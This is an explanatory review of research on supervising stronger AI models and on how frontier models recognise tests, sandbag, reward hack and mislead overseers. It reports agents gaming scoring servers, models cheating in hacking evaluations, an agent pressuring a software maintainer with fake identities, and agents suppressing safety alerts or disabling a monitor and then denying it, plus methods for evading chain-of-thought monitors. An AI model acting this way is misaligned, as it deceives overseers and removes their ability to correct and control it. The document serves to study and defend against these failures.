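For chess, the supervisor labelled examples for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled examples for an even larger one. This resembles the chains of trusted guards in nested oversight. Adding the intermediate model helped because plain training in chess worked well across small gaps between supervisor and student but badly across large ones. It made little difference on the language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

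The preference task is the most worrying of the three because it is what a reward model does. If the supervisor scored 60 per cent and the ceiling were 80, a PGR of 0.1 would put the student at 62. The extra training on conversations raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues raised it to between 0.3 and 0.4 by also stopping the training at the best moment, but they needed the correct answers to identify that moment. They concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

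### Why a student can outdo its teacher, and when it copies the mistakes

Suppose a supervisor gets 30 per cent of its labels wrong at random, and the student has seen 25 examples that it recognises as the same kind of question. If the student goes with the majority label, it learns the wrong answer only when at least 13 of the 25 labels are wrong. The chance of that is about 2 per cent, so the student can be far more accurate than its supervisor.

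Now suppose the supervisor is always wrong about the same 30 per cent of questions, perhaps because it prefers longer answers. The majority label on those questions is then wrong too, and more examples teach the student the same errors more thoroughly. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

Real students fall somewhere between these cases. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some of the errors. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. The student seems to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's mistakes later.

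Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, though this may not hold for future models that know how humans go wrong.

A student model's activations may also hold better answers than the model gives. Burns and colleagues trained a simple probe to read the correct answer from a model's activations. Training the model on weak labels raised the probe's average accuracy across several language tasks from 72 to 78 per cent. But the researchers used correct answers to train the probe, and an overseer without any would need another way to find the right signal.

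Later theory supports the idea that the student outperforms its supervisor mainly because of what it already knows. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that without pretraining, a strong model cannot learn the task from its supervisor's noisy labels. Pretraining gives it a starting point from which it can overcome the supervisor's systematic bias.

Pretraining doesn't always help the student overcome its supervisor's errors, however. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where the supervisor and the unlabelled examples are both biased. For instance, if a hospital scans most of its sickest patients on one machine, a supervisor may learn to associate that machine with illness, and the student's examples will show the same pattern. Weak-to-strong training can fail in such cases, but the paper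 proposes a remedy.

The most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student learns, and this varies from student to student. A supervisor that makes scattered mistakes on 30 per cent of examples could be better than one that is consistently wrong about 20 per cent. A developer would need some correct answers to find out which is better.

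The supervisor's confident mistakes are especially harmful when the new examples differ from those it was trained on. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore tries to learn when the student should trust a label, instead of treating all labels alike.

### Bringing out answers without any labels

If the stronger model already contains the information needed to answer correctly, it may not need the supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. On a task where people were right about 60 per cent of the time, this method reached 80 per cent accuracy, matching training on the correct answers.

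The method works only if the idea the developer has in mind stands out to the model. As a test, the researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to pick the better of two poems. The model had no way to know about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

A more dangerous failure would be for the model to settle on a different idea that looks like the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests where this could happen. In one, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, but the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were true, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

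Canavan and colleagues also tried questions with no objective answer, and training sets in which nearly every example was safe, as would be normal for a system that looks for malicious code. Some of the methods they tested train on easy labelled questions and rely on that training carrying over to hard ones. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The researchers could see the failures because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, someone might mistake a division of statements by politics for a division into true and false.

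### Nine agents search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong supervision. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. OpenAI's student models had done worst on this kind of task.

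Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. If the supervisor scored 60 per cent and the ceiling were 80, these PGRs would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent. The search cost about $18,000.

Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared their findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

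One of their methods weighs the supervisor's label against the student's own opinion. Suppose the student starts out 80 per cent sure that answer A is better, and a supervisor who is right 60 per cent of the time picks B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the student should train on A. If the supervisor were right 90 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the student should train on B. The agent's method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example, trains the student on the corrected labels, and then repeats the process with the student's improved opinions. It achieved a PGR of 0.78.

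Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a pattern that separates contradictory statements, and gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. Canavan and colleagues had found that this kind of search, like other techniques they examined, could identify a pattern that tracks something other than truth.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' best ideas on new tasks, which involved checking solutions to maths and coding problems. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

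The researchers also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which answers are helpful. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the Bayesian one, which had scored 0.78. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. That fits the formula, because a student that starts at 50 per cent will follow its supervisor.

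Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for the model's opinion would have helped. They tested only one idea, so the approach may still work on large models, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one found that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer instead of using the supervisor's labels. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some retrained a model many times and kept the version that happened to score highest, and some worked out hidden test answers from small changes in their scores.

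None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected.

Some of the tricks would have passed a normal check for overfitting. The researchers had set aside harder problems to test whether methods worked on unfamiliar material, but methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data did well on the harder problems too.

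Even honest agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could use the test results to guide their search. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. The results on maths and code are better evidence for the best method, because the agents developed it on a different task.

### Training against ten alignment failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner dropped the weak supervisor and had agents train models directly against tests of bad behaviour. They gave each of ten problems to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each proposed method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

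For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to perfection that training covers:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

This differs from PGR because the top of the scale is a perfect score, whether or not the model could reach it with correct labels. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. With two benchmarks, closing 90 per cent of the gap on one and 40 per cent on the other gives 60 per cent, but closing none of it on the other gives zero, so an agent couldn't score well by solving only the easiest benchmark.

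| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
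| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

About three quarters of the methods built their training data partly from the model's own answers. In one method against deception, the model answers a question under no pressure and is then trained to give the same answer when the prompt pushes it towards a lie. As in weak-to-strong supervision, the training mostly brings out something the model can already do.

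Twenty-eight human safety researchers also proposed methods and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and after 14.5 hours for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Other researchers had written most of the benchmarks. For jailbreaks, the agents trained against HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which together supplied three styles of attack. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks and read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each to check that it measured the right thing. They kept one more test per problem hidden from the agents, and the agents' top method improved the model on all ten hidden tests. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

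As a final check, they used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. They wrote a short instruction and a scoring guide for each problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the scenarios, played the user and graded the answers. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. This is a good test of whether the methods work in new situations, though Claude models did the research as well as running and grading the test.

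The improvement depended on having several benchmarks. In another experiment, three teams of agents each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. The typical agent closed 69, 24 or 79 per cent of the gap on its benchmark, depending on the team. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it hadn't seen, the average change was close to zero. A model can evidently learn to resist the jailbreaks in one test without becoming harder to jailbreak in general.

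A model could easily look safe by refusing more often. Some methods in that experiment left the model answering only a few per cent of harmless requests, and an automatic check rejected those methods. The same problem appeared when agents tried to fix ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while another scored 48.0 but failed because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

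The check on general ability used so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. In the ten main runs, the winning methods all made the models somewhat worse at following precise instructions. For five problems, including jailbreaks, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, and the methods still passed the check.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a winning method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to write down what they are doing, but warns that future models may not.

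The study also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so the result is little evidence about larger differences in ability. Sonnet 5 was also working directly towards the audit score, and the comparison covers only the failures in that audit.

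### Scoring a method without the correct answers

All these studies relied on tests with known answers or on a judge the researchers trusted. Someone overseeing a superhuman system on work nobody can check would have neither, and couldn't calculate a PGR, because both the student's score and the ceiling depend on the correct answers.

They could still measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor, but they couldn't infer much about the student's accuracy from that. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the student gives a different answer to 30 per cent of them. The student scores 90 per cent if it disagrees only where the supervisor is wrong, and 30 per cent if it disagrees only where the supervisor is right.

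The overseer could instead choose a method that worked on questions with known answers and hope that it works on the others. The April results show why this is risky. The agents' second idea worked on chat and maths but harmed the student on code, and nobody would have known this without the correct answers for code.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute turn this into a general objection to handing alignment research to AI agents. They say such research is full of tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. A developer could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to mark, but can't directly measure whether the skill carries over without being able to mark the real task.

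Even if AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, training them on whether people approve or reject their research will remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they miss.

Wen and colleagues accept that their problem was unusually easy to score. They reply that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". If agents can test methods for about $22 an hour, people can spend their time finding measurements that the agents can't easily cheat. Anthropic also hopes a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields could train agents to judge vaguer things, such as whether a research project has a sensible scope.

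This division of labour is reasonable as long as people can design the measurements. But the objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies to the hope of moving on to vaguer tasks, because a developer would have to know that the method works on such tasks before trusting the agents it had trained. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start inventing metrics. People designed PGR, but a hidden flaw in an agent-designed metric would affect all the later research that used it.

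Chen and colleagues cite this objection as a reason for choosing problems that already have benchmarks, where an objective test can measure whether a fix works. That test still depends on human judgement, because somebody had to decide what counts as deception or a harmful answer. It would be much harder to write a benchmark for subtle sabotage in research that no expert fully understands.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in the sandwiching experiments. They could also give a model research problems that people solved only after its training cutoff, and compare its conclusions with the human findings. Either test could expose a method that doesn't work, but a method that passed might still fail on questions too hard for any expert.

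Some failures may also be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict such failures from the problems of earlier AI systems, so that researchers know what to test for before the next system arrives.

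## Capable models that recognise tests, cheat or mislead their overseers

A jailbreak test measures how a model responds when a user attacks it, but gives little information about how it behaves otherwise. A model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's most jailbreak-resistant model when it was released in September 2026. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it read succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

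Astra misbehaved less often than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. Those results are reassuring only if Astra behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Tests tend to differ from real work: a task may be impossible, or a simulated colleague may reply in a way no real one would. More capable models are probably better at noticing these differences. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader, the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about its grading to tests whose questions the model saw during training.

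To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Sol and Astra each continue it with simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness of the test therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

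Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found more awareness of being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model, because this awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days.

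The effect on a clean result can be small or enormous. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves in a share r of cases. If it recognises a share a of the test cases, the test will find misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − a)r

If the model recognises half the cases as tests, the true failure rate is twice the measured one, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 99 per cent, the true rate is a hundred times the measured one. 3,000 runs without a failure would normally put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, but if the model recognised 90 per cent of them as tests, only 300 count and the bound rises to about 1 per cent. The developer doesn't know what share the model recognises, and can get only a rough minimum from what the model writes.

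Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour in itself. It can even make a model look worse than it is because, as OpenAI points out, a model may act carelessly when it wrongly assumes its surroundings aren't real.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. AI companies often decide how tightly to control a model by measuring what it can do. OpenAI, for instance, tightened its internal security because Astra was so good at hacking. A model that aimed to avoid such controls would have a reason to do badly on those tests. It could also do poor work on purpose when asked to check another model or help with safety research.

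When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it could do so in ways that monitors built to detect sandbagging missed. A deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one, so the answers alone may not reveal sandbagging. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without instructions.

Apollo measured how often models did bad work without being told to. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no sabotage when Astra helped with safety research at a simulated AI company. Astra often recognises tests, so its low rates are only weak evidence of how it would behave in real research.

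Low scores often have innocent explanations, such as a broken test or an answer in the wrong format. OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on several medical benchmarks because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

A developer can look for hidden ability by training a copy of the model on a few correct answers. If the copy's score rises by more than that small amount of training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. This check works only on tasks with known answers.

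### Cheating for a better score

Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the intended task. Training encourages it whenever a shortcut earns the same reward as honest work. On an impossible task, a shortcut may be the only way to score.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tests in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit what the model may attack. AISI counted any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, and researchers checked the monitor against examples they had found by hand.

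All five models cheated without being prompted to. The Decoder reports the rates AISI found, each based on 475 runs. Gray Swan has since measured how often newer models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging results across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Type of task | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hacking (AISI) | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking (AISI) | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking (AISI) | 11.4% |
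| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking (AISI) | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking (AISI) | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | 0.8% |

The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Within AISI's figures, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and thinks how a company trains its models matters a great deal. AISI's rates are minimums, since the monitor may have missed some cheating.

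Some of the cheating may have been a misunderstanding, because the task was to hack something and a model could easily be wrong about which targets the rules allowed. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. It is harder to excuse the model that tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, setting off a security alert, after AISI accidentally gave it an impossible task.

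OpenAI's newer models seem to cheat less. The company took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 per cent. In another test, the models ran into a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

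This improvement supports the critic of FAR.AI's 2023 post, who expected companies to notice cheating and train it away. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score shows that this doesn't happen automatically. The critic also assumed that people could see the cheating, which is less certain with Astra than it was with Sol.

### Persuading the overseer

A model can also get bad work approved by persuading the person who checks it, and training for approval can encourage this.

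In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model could steer people's decisions. In the study, 120 people consulted an AI adviser on four decisions, including which candidate to hire and how much access to give a coding agent. For two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. People without protection made the choice that served the adviser's hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time.

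Some of them would have made that choice anyway, so the figure overstates the effect of persuasion. The adviser was also following instructions to manipulate people. Giving it information about a person's personality and experience did not make it significantly more successful.

In July 2026 a model tried to win over a real reviewer without being told to. AISI had given agents a hacking challenge with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

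AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had gone unnoticed since 25 July because nothing was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Some circumstances partly excuse the agents' behaviour. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits, although other agents broke those limits even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI also doesn't know how far they believed they were in a simulation.

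AISI later built a simulated version of this situation and tested Astra on it. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, but ruling it out more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

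### Incidents at OpenAI

Most of these results come from situations that researchers designed to bring out bad behaviour. The incidents at OpenAI include ones that happened during a training run, during employees' ordinary work, and in tests that also affected other people's systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR (2026), which investigated the breach with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

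OpenAI missed or failed to act on early warning signs, including a security tool's alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. The activity leading up to it had begun in May.

OpenAI disclosed another incident only after outside researchers had published their findings. Its agents had been using a German-language coding wiki since mid-May and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The company said it had not disclosed the incident earlier because it was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from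 addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had shut the agents down.

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for reporting such incidents, along with six reports from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The reports described models that hid mistakes and made up data (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

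Four days later, an internal research model gained limited access to the live internet during training. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the first connection, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI report reveals how AI models escape security controls* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it repaired the weakness.

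### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In two incidents in October, agents disabled part of their oversight during routine engineering work. Zorz (2026) describes the sequence of events in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was under an instruction not to post messages in the company's chat system while searching it. The agent first concluded that the instruction didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received a warning. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

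In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying part of a system from other code. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked whether it had disabled the monitor, it said no.

Neither case received the highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts security staff, and no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI published its account on 20 October, about two weeks after the second case. It had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software without monitoring.

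OpenAI's agents may have disabled their own monitoring because of what the company calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent reads its instructions too broadly in trying to finish its task. OpenAI hasn't ruled out a specific tendency to evade monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation", ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported. To investigate, the company plans to compare similar tasks, rerun the agents from the same point, and examine the models' activations.

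The over-persistence explanation is plausible, partly because agents probably misread instructions all the time and minor misreadings, such as one that changes the colour of a button, don't lead to incident reports. The false denial is harder to explain this way, because the agent had no instruction left to misread once the user had asked directly.

OpenAI's tests had suggested that Astra wouldn't do this. In one, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. In a simulated workplace, it never weakened security. These results were a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in October because the situation was slightly different. Nothing had blocked the agent, and it could interpret its task as permission.

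The replayed coding tasks were a better warning. Astra's rate of serious flags was only 0.063 per cent, but at that rate a million tasks would produce about 630.

OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to shut down any work that lacks adequate monitoring. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

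Nobody can calculate from public disclosures how often agents misbehave in real use. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Anthropic published 21 of them and OpenAI published three. The difference probably reflects how much each company had disclosed by early 2026 more than how its models behaved.

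### Reading what a model writes as it reasons

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions or cheating. It can work because models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a complicated plan to cheat will probably leave traces in that reasoning.

OpenAI tests this by having one model answer questions about what another has done. Its score is essentially

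(share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour and clears 90 per cent of innocent work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions. In the main comparison, the monitor was Sol, which was weaker than the model it oversaw, as scalable oversight would require.

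Astra's reasoning helped the monitor less than Sol's did, mainly because Astra writes less of it. Astra can also control what it writes. When researchers gave models rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them 60.9 per cent of the time in passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Sol did so 16.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. In one example, Astra had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and answered correctly.

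A trivia question needs little reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text. The danger may therefore be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. There are more of these tasks than before, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

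OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra has so much control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that the cause was not grading the reasoning directly during training. Such grading could teach a model to hide its intentions.

Even honest reasoning may not reveal cheating. In AISI's hacking tests, models often wrote nothing about the action that broke the rules. Sometimes a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

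Monitors can read a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI told models to carry out secret sabotage alongside a coding task, then checked which monitors noticed. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning. A specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost all the sabotage. The company's everyday monitoring was less reliable at judging urgency, and sometimes gave Astra's sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team, as also happened with the real agents in October.

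The researchers in these experiments knew what sabotage they had requested, which is an advantage over ordinary monitoring. Actions such as copying protected files look suspicious to almost any monitor. But if a model quietly does poor safety research, its actions may look normal, so a monitor has to rely on the reasoning that Astra has started to leave out.

### Reading internal states

A model's activations may also show that it recognises a test, even when it doesn't say so in writing. Anthropic looked for such signs in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for interpreting the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to have influenced a concrete choice.

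*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The critic objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The safety results would be in doubt if awareness made the model refuse to cheat, but the effect would hardly matter if the model only worded an answer more carefully.

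A model probably has less control over its activations than over its words, but the tools that interpret activations make mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors, for example, flagged many truthful answers when the material was unfamiliar. If a model's internal states change as it becomes more capable, its developer will have to check that the old tools still work, using cases where the right interpretation is already known.

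### An AI that warns people of manipulation

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested a defence against persuasion. A second model, called a warden, read the conversation between the person and the manipulative adviser and sent the person private warnings. It couldn't block messages or see the adviser's private reasoning. With the warnings, the share of people who made the choice the adviser was promoting fell from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent.

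The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash adviser. In further simulations, where other models replaced the human participants, even wardens much less capable than the adviser reduced manipulation by 21.2 percentage points on average. These results are some of the better evidence that a weaker AI can help people deal with a stronger one. They also fit the results of the used-car negotiations, though weaker buyers there often couldn't use the warnings.

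The warden cut the adviser's success by 45 percentage points on the investment decision but by only 19 on hiring, and the hiring reduction was not statistically significant. The warden also raised false alarms. In hiring, for instance, it too often treated an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. When the adviser was honest, the share of people who made the appropriate choice was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden than without one.

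False alarms matter a lot if most advisers are honest. Suppose a share m of conversations involve manipulation. Counting every decision equally, the warden does more good than harm when

35.0m > 8.6(1 − m)

which means that m must be above about 20 per cent. If only one conversation in 100 is manipulative, the warden prevents about 3.5 bad decisions per 1,000 conversations and spoils about 85 good ones. This is too harsh on the warden, because some of the changed decisions did little damage. Instead of opening a whole folder to an honest coding agent, for example, people usually offered it the particular files it needed. A developer might still prefer to use wardens only for important decisions, where manipulation would be much more costly than excessive caution.

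The adviser in this study never saw the warden's warnings and could not train against them. A model trained against them could learn which kinds of persuasion the warden misses, just as models learn to exploit an AI judge.

### Making a clean test believable

If developers suspect that a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test, they can try suppressing the pattern in its activations that corresponds to being in a test, then run the test again. More misbehaviour would suggest that awareness of the test had improved the first result. No change would be reassuring, provided the developers could show that they had suppressed the awareness and not just damaged the model.

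They could also check whether their tests can catch the problem. One team could train a model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, and ask another team to examine it without knowing what is wrong. If the second team finds nothing, its clean results for other models deserve little trust. Success would be weaker evidence that the tests work, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that develops by itself.

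Outside testers need enough time and access for this work. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

More realistic tests also help. To measure how realistic its replayed coding tasks were, OpenAI showed Sol the original version of a task and Astra's simulated version, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulation 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra is more capable than Sol and might detect differences that Sol missed.

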